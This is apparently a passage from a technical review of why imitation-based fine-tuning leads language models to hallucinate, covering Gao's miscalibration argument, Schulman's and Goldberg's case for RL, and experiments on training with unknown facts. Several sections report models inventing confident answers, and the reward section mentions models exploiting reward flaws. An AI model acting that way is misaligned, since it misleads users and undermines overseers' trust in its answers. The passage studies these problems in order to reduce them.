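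It is hard to tell how much of the hallucination in current models the theorem explains. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that they say "largely corroborates" the relation between hallucinations, once-seen facts and calibration. But the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that for facts on Wikipedia, the best models now fail mostly at recall, which a theorem about facts missing from the corpus does not explain. The two findings are compatible because the theorem is about obscure facts, such as the birthday of a person with one obituary, while Wikipedia covers relatively prominent ones, such as the first gig of Oasis.

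The theorem's bound on hallucination holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". The theorem assumes that the text answers each question with a fixed probability and otherwise abstains, and that this probability doesn't depend on what the model will learn. A calibrated model therefore learns how often writers abstain on a question, but not to abstain when it lacks the answer itself.

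The critics' proposal to write "I don't know" only for questions the model fails would break that assumption, because the abstentions would depend on the model's own knowledge. The bound for facts seen only once would then no longer apply. Whether the model can extend this pattern of abstaining to new questions depends on the signals of correctness that Nakkiran, Gekhman and their colleagues measured.

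## The argument that imitation teaches a model to claim more than it knows

The argument starts from the mismatch between what a model knows and what the people who write its training answers know. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, used probability to work out what a model learns under this mismatch. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley and proposed separate roles for imitation and RL. Goldberg's essay, from the same month, retells Schulman's argument in more detail and draws the strongest conclusion of the three, that RL is necessary.

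### Acting on a guess about what the demonstrator knew

Gao considers an assistant that can ask a question before it acts. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but if it imitates that person well, it will ask just as rarely.

Call the prompt $x$ and the demonstrator's answer or action $a$. Let $z$ stand for whatever the demonstrator knew that the model has no access to. The demonstrator chooses $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x, z)$, but the training data contain only $x$ and $a$. Over many examples, the answer $a$ therefore follows the prompt $x$ with frequency

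$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, a perfect imitator reproduces these frequencies, so it draws its answers from this sum.

Another way to sample from the same sum is to pick a value of $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$ and then answer as the demonstrator would have answered knowing that $z$. This produces each answer as often as sampling from the sum directly. A perfect imitator therefore acts as if it had guessed the missing information and then treated the guess as an observation. The model need not carry out these two steps internally, since the equivalence concerns only its outputs.

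For a birthday, $z$ is the true date. A demonstrator who knows the date always writes it down rather than "I don't know". The probability of "I don't know" is therefore zero for every value of $z$, so the sum over $z$ is also zero, and the imitator outputs a random date instead.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) proves the same result for agents that act in simulated worlds. An agent that imitates a better-informed teacher learns the average of what the teacher does across situations that look alike to the agent, which the paper calls policy averaging. In one example, an agent faces several doors, say four. The first has a prize of 1 behind it and opens only with a code, which the agent would have to learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One hides a prize of 2, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The teacher knows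 where the prize of 2 is and always goes to it. The imitator learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, which earns it −0.67 on average. Entering the code would earn it 1 every time, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

Saying "I don't know" is like entering the code. It is never the best choice for someone who knows $z$, but it can be the best choice for someone who doesn't. If $U(a,z)$ is the value of action $a$ when the facts are $z$, an agent without access to $z$ should choose

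$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, U(a, z)$$

The imitator instead mixes the actions that would be best for each value of $z$. Suppose a correct date scores 1, a wrong date −1 and "I don't know" 0. Guessing a birthday then scores about −0.99 on average, so the agent should abstain, although no demonstrator who knew the date would have abstained. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes a similar point about exploration, which an expert who can already see everything has no reason to demonstrate.

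Gao's title is compatible with the evidence that models trained on log loss are well calibrated. That evidence concerns the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, while the title concerns how often the model asks, hedges or abstains. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has accurate probabilities over answers. But it has copied its habits of asking, hedging and abstaining from people with different knowledge, so it writes "She was born on 15 June" as someone who had looked it up would.

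One remedy would be to put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt. Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much knowledge they never write down. Worse, if the developers leave something out, the model fills the gap with a guess, and nothing in its output shows that it guessed.

The missing $z$ can also be the person's skill rather than a fact about the world. Gao imagines a task with a small penalty for using a calculator. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses it. A model that is worse at arithmetic should use it more, but it copies the person's habit and makes mistakes, even though both see the same problem.

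Developers sometimes create such a gap on purpose. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate outputs it produced when given extra information, such as the correct solution. The teacher and student have the same stored knowledge and differ only in their prompts. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared outputs under four levels of extra information and found that richer information led to shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of uncertainty. A student that copies this reasoning also copies confidence that came from a solution it doesn't have. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested two such methods on models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the reported gains do not consistently carry over to new problems. They attribute much of the gain to overfitting or to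 the transfer of existing reasoning habits, so their result is consistent with Gao's concern but does not isolate it as the cause.

### The cost in an invented example

Suppose the people who write the training answers know the answers to 90% of a set of questions and write "I don't know" for the rest. The model knows the answers to 40%, unrelated to which ones the people know, and its guesses are always wrong.

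A perfect imitator abstains on 10% of the questions, as the people do. It cannot predict which 10% they would decline, so it abstains at the same rate on questions it knows and questions it doesn't. It therefore answers 36% of all the questions correctly (nine-tenths of the 40% it knows) and invents answers to 54% (nine-tenths of the 60% it doesn't know). The table compares this with a model that abstains exactly when it lacks the answer, and also shows the reverse case, in which the model knows more than the people.

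| People know | Model knows | Model's behavior | Right | Invented | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | Imitates the people | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| 90% | 40% | Abstains when it lacks the answer | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | Imitates the people | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | Abstains when it lacks the answer | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The assumption that the two sets of known questions are unrelated is unrealistic, since obscure questions are hard for both people and models. But dropping it can lower the share of invented answers only slightly. If the people know everything the model knows, a perfect imitator never abstains on a question it can answer, so it gets 40% right. It still answers 90% of all questions, so it invents answers to 50%, the lowest share possible under any overlap. In general, if people answer a share $h$ of the questions and the model knows a smaller share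 $k$, a perfect imitator must get at least $h - k$ wrong, as long as its guesses are wrong.

When the demonstrators know less than the model, the model makes few errors but withholds most of what it knows. If it can gather information before acting, it will also collect facts it doesn't need, because the demonstrators needed them. Gao considers this wasteful but less dangerous than overconfidence, and notes that it could lead people to underestimate what the model can do. The same model can err in both directions if the demonstrators know more than it does about one subject and less about another.

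### When the model takes its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens after a model guesses. In its smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on recordings in which the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

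When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. This is Gao's two-step guess. But the model then predicts that the box it has opened contains the prize, with certainty, because every opened box in the recordings did. The true probability is one half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causal inference, means that someone intervened to make $a$ happen, so $a$ gives no evidence about what came before. Opening box 1 reveals where the prize is when the expert does it, but not when the model does. A model that has only learned to predict recordings treats the two cases alike, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

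A language model processes its own earlier words the same way it processes the user's. Once it has written "She was born on 15 June", it is likely to add that she is a Gemini, because people who write down a date of birth usually know it. The date was one guess among 365, but the model writes the rest of the answer as if the date were a fact.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect over several steps with a five-lever game. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time. In two of the three twenty-round runs they show, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence mostly repeated a wrong lever despite poor payouts. A model that learned only from the payouts moved towards the best lever in all three of its runs. Six runs are too few to test the effect, but the mechanism follows from the probabilities.

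More recordings of the expert would not help, because even recordings of every possible sequence of choices and payouts would not show what the expert would have done after the model's own choice in the same situation. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what they would have done at each point. This teaches the model not to treat its own actions as evidence.

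Ortega and colleagues' remedy does not stop the model from guessing. The corrected model still behaves as if it had drawn a value of $z$ and acted on it. In the lever game this is a good strategy, called Thompson sampling, because the payout helps to show whether the guess was right. But a person who asks a chatbot for a birthday just gets the guess. The remedy deals with what follows a guess, so it does not solve Gao's problem of when to guess.

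They also say that treating past outputs as evidence does little harm if the conversation reveals most of what the expert knew, and none if the expert had no hidden information.

### Schulman's picture of fine-tuning

Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department announced Schulman's lecture under the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a language model's stored knowledge to a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by links. In this picture, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads from the graph and outputs tokens.

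Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already stores this fact, it learns to respond to a question by outputting the stored answer, which is useful for other questions too.

Suppose a training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", but the model has not stored that fact. With no stored answer to read, the model can only learn from the example to output a plausible title. The answer in the data is true, but the behavior it teaches will produce false answers elsewhere. Training can also cause the opposite mistake. The Decoder reports that training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information, and an "I don't know" written for a question the model could have answered should have the same effect.

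Gao's derivation describes a perfect imitator, the end point of training. In Schulman's picture, even modest fine-tuning might move a model in that direction, because a few examples teach a behavior that applies to every question. This argument is looser, since nobody has shown that a model's knowledge and its behavior separate so neatly.

Schulman still saw a use for imitation in training models to be honest. Many base models would rarely output "I don't know" without some examples, so he wanted fine-tuning data in which the writer expresses doubt, challenges a premise or admits a mistake. Imitation can teach a model how to do these things but not when, because the writers' doubts reflect the limits of their own knowledge, so Schulman left the question of when to RL. In the example where the writers can answer 90% of the questions and the model can answer 40%, imitation teaches the model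 to say "I don't know" to 10% of them. RL would have to raise that share to 60% and move the abstentions to the questions that the model cannot answer.

This only works if the model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. On the podcast TalkRL, Schulman argued that it does. He said next-token training gives models well-calibrated probabilities for single tokens, so they should also have the information to judge longer statements. OpenAI's instruction-following model of the time, he said, could tell that it knew the facts at the core of its knowledge but had trouble at the edge. Later measurements by Nakkiran, Gekhman and their colleagues partly support him. They show that the signal exists, but that a model's output probabilities do not capture all of it.

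### Goldberg's case that RL is necessary

Goldberg restricts the argument to requests for a true answer from the model's stored knowledge. It does not apply when a user supplies a text and asks for a summary, because everything the model needs is in the prompt, or when a user asks for a story, because the model is free to invent.

For these requests, Goldberg considers what a model learns from a training example whose answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because developers want it to handle questions outside the training data. Or it may generalize from the example, which is normally the aim of training, but here it would learn to produce answers it has no basis for. Goldberg summarizes this as "supervised training teaches the model to lie", although the argument doesn't depend on the model intending to deceive.

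Under RL, the model might also begin by guessing, and some guesses would earn a good score. But guesses about facts are usually wrong, so Goldberg expects the bad scores over many questions to push the model to use its stored knowledge or abstain.

He also sees a difficulty for RL, which can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never outputs it. He suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining and continuing with RL, which matches Schulman's division of labor. The starting point also matters in the door example of Weihs and colleagues, where the agent would do worse with RL after imitation than with RL alone. Imitation has taught it to go straight to the unlocked doors, so it would find the code only by chance. Similarly, a model trained only on confident answers would have to discover abstaining by chance.

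Goldberg and Schulman extend the argument to distillation. In 2023, many developers were training small open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, using a recipe known as Alpaca. Schulman predicted that the small models would hallucinate more, since they would learn to answer questions that only the larger model could answer. Goldberg adds that a student may also copy the teacher's abstentions and decline questions it could have answered. If the teacher knows 90% of the answers and the student knows an unrelated 40%, the figures are the same as for human writers, including the 4% of questions on which the student abstains despite knowing the answer.

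### What the argument takes for granted

Gao's derivation requires that the demonstrator's answer depend on something the model lacks. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training agents from better-informed teachers, states that the student can match the teacher exactly if, given what the student can see, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's action. Summarizing a supplied article nearly meets this condition. Weihs and colleagues found, in a simulated search task, that students learned better from teachers whose view of the world was more like their own. A demonstrator with nearly the same knowledge as the model would therefore do much less harm than an expert.

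A second premise is that people preparing data for supervised training cannot avoid the harmful examples because, as Goldberg writes, "we don't know what the model knows". That fairly described how companies collected answers, but the critics propose testing the model first and writing "I don't know" only where it fails. Gao's sum still holds for such data, but $z$ now includes whether the model knows the answer. If the model has a usable signal of this, imitating the data perfectly means abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

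This weakens Goldberg's claim that RL is necessary. The argument shows that the training signal must depend on what the particular model knows. RL meets that requirement by scoring the model's own answers, but a well-chosen set of written answers might meet it too. Schulman's belief that models can estimate what they know even supports the critics, because supervised training could use the same estimate.

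The case for RL also rests on an assumption about the reward. Gao writes that a model earns the most reward when it is calibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence both lower its reward, but this depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it, so RL will teach the model to guess. Gao also warned that a model can learn to exploit flaws in its reward, so he hoped for a hybrid method that would make it easy to correct a model's calibration and hard to change anything else. Schulman acknowledged that human raters reward answers that sound right.

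### Whether fine-tuning simply stores the new fact

Readers of Goldberg's essay objected to the "Solo" example. One commenter thought Schulman meant fine-tuning that changes only the last few layers of the network and so leaves its knowledge unchanged. The commenter argued that if developers update all the parameters, the model also learns the fact, just as it learns facts in pretraining without learning to lie. Another agreed that training on "Solo" makes that answer more probable the next time someone asks, which is the desired result.

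They are right about that one question, but likening fine-tuning to pretraining does not settle the matter, because pretraining has the same problem. The people who wrote the pretraining text also knew things that the model cannot infer, so a base model invents birthdays.

The loss itself shows why both sides have a point. The probability of the answer "Solo" is the probability that the model names a title at all, multiplied by the probability that it picks "Solo" if it does. The loss is therefore a sum of two parts:

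$$-\ln p(\text{Solo} \mid x) = -\ln p(\text{names a title} \mid x) \;-\; \ln p(\text{Solo} \mid x, \text{names a title})$$

Suppose the model initially outputs "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 50 titles, one of which is "Solo". The loss is 4.61, of which 0.69 comes from saying "I don't know" half the time and 3.91 from spreading the other half over 50 titles (figures rounded). The model can reduce the second part only by learning this particular fact, as the commenters say it will, but it can reduce the first just by naming a title more often. That change can carry over to other film questions, where the model would still be choosing among 50 titles and would be wrong 98% of the time.

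Another reader asked how a model could learn to lie from data in which every answer is correct. A reply in the same thread gave the example of country populations. A model can memorize every population in its fine-tuning data and still not know the populations of countries left out of it. But it has learned to answer questions about those countries with a number. Kalai and colleagues use a theorem to make the same point about pretraining on error-free text.

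The reply works for populations because no rule leads from one country's figure to another's, but addition follows a general method. One commenter recalled an OpenAI talk about a model that could add two 40-digit numbers but made mistakes when adding a 40-digit number to a 25-digit one, until further training fixed this. The commenter did not know whether that training included RL, but correct worked sums could in principle teach a method that also works on new sums, so training on answers the model cannot yet produce is not always harmful. The argument applies most clearly to arbitrary facts, to which Kalai and Vempala also restrict their claim.

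Schulman's picture also leaves out facts that the model has stored but cannot recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common in the best current models. If "Solo" is such a fact, training on it might improve the model's recall instead of teaching it to invent titles. Only experiments can show how far fine-tuning teaches facts, recall or a readiness to guess.

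## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

To find out whether training on answers like "Solo" teaches a model facts or a readiness to guess, researchers need to know what the model could answer beforehand. The experiments below therefore start by testing the model on each question.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model from 2023, on short factual questions from Wikidata. To sort the questions, they used a method called SLiCK, in which they put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers.

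| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, a sampled answer sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
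| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems mostly accurate, because models fine-tuned on other questions got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. But sorting the questions took more than 15 million answers from the model, so testing a model's knowledge before writing its training data can require a lot of computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown ones. The test questions had no subjects or answers in common with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

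The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set then made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and the Unknown examples did clear harm. A linear formula describes the relationship well:

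$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula gives a test accuracy of 44.2% for a model that has learned a set of known facts and 28.6% for one that has learned a set of Unknown facts.

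Accuracy fell even on the facts the base model knew best. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When a model could answer a question after pretraining but gets it wrong after fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues call the error a hallucination with respect to pre-existing knowledge. They do not distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but no longer recalls.

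Training on MaybeKnown examples gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples, the facts the model knew most surely. The difference came largely from facts the model recalled less reliably, on which the two models scored 69.9% and 60.1% respectively. A developer who keeps only facts that the model always gets right will therefore lose some recall.

The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that did not appear in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of answering without knowledge, as Schulman's account predicts. They also found that longer training did not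 lower accuracy on attempted questions if the Unknown examples were given the answer "I don't know".

### Unfamiliar examples and the default answer

The PaLM 2-S study measures how often a model fails on facts it used to know. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model outputs for these questions.

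Their hypothesis starts from the training loss. For a familiar example, the model can reduce the loss by connecting the question to an answer it already stores. For an unfamiliar one this is hard, but the model can still reduce the loss by learning what kind of answer such examples usually have. The best it can do without using the question at all is a single distribution over answers, which they call an intelligent "blind guess":

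$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$, and $s_i$ is the target answer for question $x_i$ or, in RL, the rule that scores answers to it. With log loss, the distribution that minimizes the sum gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

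The prediction was tested on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. One experiment used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. One copy of the model was fine-tuned on data in which the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. Another was fine-tuned on data in which half of those answers were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

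Another experiment used the trivia collection TriviaQA and three sets of labels:

- With the true answer on every training example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it output "I don't know" more and more often.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

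The last case resembles the situation Gao and Schulman describe, in which people write "I don't know" based on their own knowledge. The model copied the frequency of "I don't know" in the labels, as a perfect imitator would, but learned nothing about when to abstain.

Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. With four options, a random guess scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed in the first version and increasingly abstained in the second, so the treatment of unfamiliar examples in training determined the models' default response.

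Kang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict whether an answer was right, and these models fell back on a default for unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in training were right, the reward model tended to predict that new unfamiliar answers were right, and if they were all wrong, it tended to predict that new ones were wrong. RL with a learned reward model can therefore reward invented answers on topics unfamiliar to the reward model.

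These results come from short answers by one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. They are still the most direct evidence in this section for Schulman's account, because they show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. They also support his critics, because the training that produced "I don't know" in the right places was still supervised, with only the labels changed.

### Forgetting, and two ways to prevent it

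In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) return to the loss of known facts and suggest that it is a form of forgetting, a familiar problem in research on models that learn one thing after another. They too use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

The researchers used SLiCK to pick 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions for training, and tested the model on other HighlyKnown questions. Most of their results are for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test questions reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the Unknown questions out of the training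 data, there was no such fall.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT without Unknown questions | – | 95.8% |
| Only feed-forward parameters trained | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only attention parameters trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Training only the attention part taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, and it preserved the old ones. This is useful when a developer wants to change a model's style without adding knowledge. The result only partly held for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single group of parameters within the attention part.

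The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts too. The term means something different here from the methods described earlier, in which the teacher sees extra information in its prompt. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known questions, so that it learns the format. They keep a frozen copy of this model, with parameters $\theta_1$, as the teacher. The student continues training on known and Unknown questions together, with a loss that also penalizes it for moving away from the teacher's probabilities:

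$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta; \theta_1)$$

For one training example with $n$ tokens, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta; \theta_1) = \tau^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(q_j \,\|\, p_j)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the training answers.
- $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible token at position $j$.
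- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, here 1.
- $\tau$ is a temperature, here 0.5. Both models divide their raw token scores by it before turning them into probabilities, which makes the comparison concentrate on the most probable tokens.

With the self-distillation loss, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, and the student learned nearly as many new facts as under standard SFT. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where standard SFT preserved about 85% of held-out known facts and self-distillation preserved about 95%.

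The penalty works through the output probabilities. Penalizing changes in the parameters was much less effective, and none of the four such methods tested got above 84%. In a separate experiment, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help at all. It seems that the model's ranking of the plausible answers has to stay in place.

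Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 64% to 43% under standard SFT, and to 58% with self-distillation. On WeaklyKnown questions, training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy the most, from around 16% to less than 5%. This agrees with the finding on PaLM 2-S that fine-tuning only on facts a model knows well reduces its recall of facts it knows less well.

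Ordinary instruction data mixes facts with other material, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points with standard SFT and rose by 3.1 points with self-distillation. These changes are small, and the test had only 229 questions, but they suggest that forgetting is much milder in normal fine-tuning than in an experiment where half the data is unknown facts and training continues until the model has memorized them.

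### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. In Schulman's, which they call behavioral, the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The second is that the model has limited capacity for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The third is interference, in which new facts disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

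To separate these possible causes of forgetting, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the amount of training were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts with either kind. If the forgetting came from a habit of answering or from a shortage of space, the kind of name should make little difference.

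After fine-tuning on a million facts about places with name-like labels, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the labels were random identifiers, the loss was never more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or identifiers left both results almost unchanged.

The researchers made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place name with pieces of identifiers, and these names gave intermediate results. They also measured how similar the untrained model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

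| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on known facts after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, a vector that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. The memory $W$ is a sum over all stored facts, and the score of an answer comes from applying it to the key:

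$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top} \qquad\qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model outputs the answer with the highest score. Learning a new fact, that $x_j$ has the answer $a_j$, changes the scores for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to this overlap. Enough such updates can raise the score of "Greece" above that of "Italy" for Milan.

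Pushes towards different countries partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of new facts. If $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $S_h$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects,

the chance of losing the old fact is roughly

$$P_{\text{loss}}(x_h) \approx g(r_h), \qquad r_h = \frac{m_h \sqrt{d}}{\eta \sqrt{S_h}}$$

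with $g$ a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and it should be worse for facts whose right answer had only a narrow lead, as it was for the MaybeKnown ones. The model also suggests why a penalty on output probabilities works better than one on parameters, because the interference appears in the scores of competing answers.

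This explanation is qualitative, and the measured similarities do not fit the formula directly. An average similarity of 0.45 would give a million random identifiers an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can reach at most 10,000, since no similarity exceeds 1. The formula would predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The overlap that matters must be narrower than the similarity in the table. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their model predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, and it does so within each experiment.

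### Losing known facts and inventing unknown ones

The experiment with identifiers is good evidence that a habit of answering does not explain the loss of known facts, but much weaker evidence against Schulman's account as a whole. His claim is about questions for which the model has no stored answer, whereas the held-out test included only questions that the model could answer reliably before fine-tuning. A model that had learned to invent a country for each unfamiliar place would still pass this test by answering that Milan is in Italy.

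The training data also contained no abstentions for any of the models. Without them, even training on known facts alone teaches a model to answer every question. To test Schulman's claim, one could start with a model that sometimes abstains, fine-tune it on the identifiers, and ask for the country of an identifier it has never seen. Schulman would expect it to name a country. If it did, the training would have taught it to invent answers while leaving its knowledge of real cities intact. The model might also learn to guess for identifiers and recall for cities, so a behavioral account is consistent with unequal damage across the two.

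Other work suggests that habit and interference may be hard to distinguish. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about some of these people by further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When all the training questions of one type, such as those about majors, were about unknown people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. A few unknown facts lowered accuracy much more when they were the only examples of their type than when the data also included known facts of that type.

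Overlap between names does not obviously predict this, since the names were of the same sort throughout, although the remaining known facts may have given the model practice at recall. A learned habit of guessing would explain it more easily. If the model has no stored answer to any training question about majors, the best it can learn from them is to guess a major. Dang and colleagues also found that these models paid less attention to the person's name when producing the answer. *PRISM* (2026) summarizes a similar result from a 2024 study by Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken the cues tied to a particular subject, so the model gives a generic, plausible answer even when it stores the right one. A model that ignores the name and answers from the type of question has learned to guess, which also makes it lose facts it knew.

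Longer answers provide more direct evidence on invention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke volunteers' written answers to 3,468 prompts into single claims. They tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim, then had another model rewrite the answers without the claims Qwen could not recall. About four-fifths of the factual claims remained. They fine-tuned on the rewritten answers and asked the resulting model for biographies of 500 people. For comparison, they ran UNIT-cut, an older method that removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

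| Training answers | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model cannot recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

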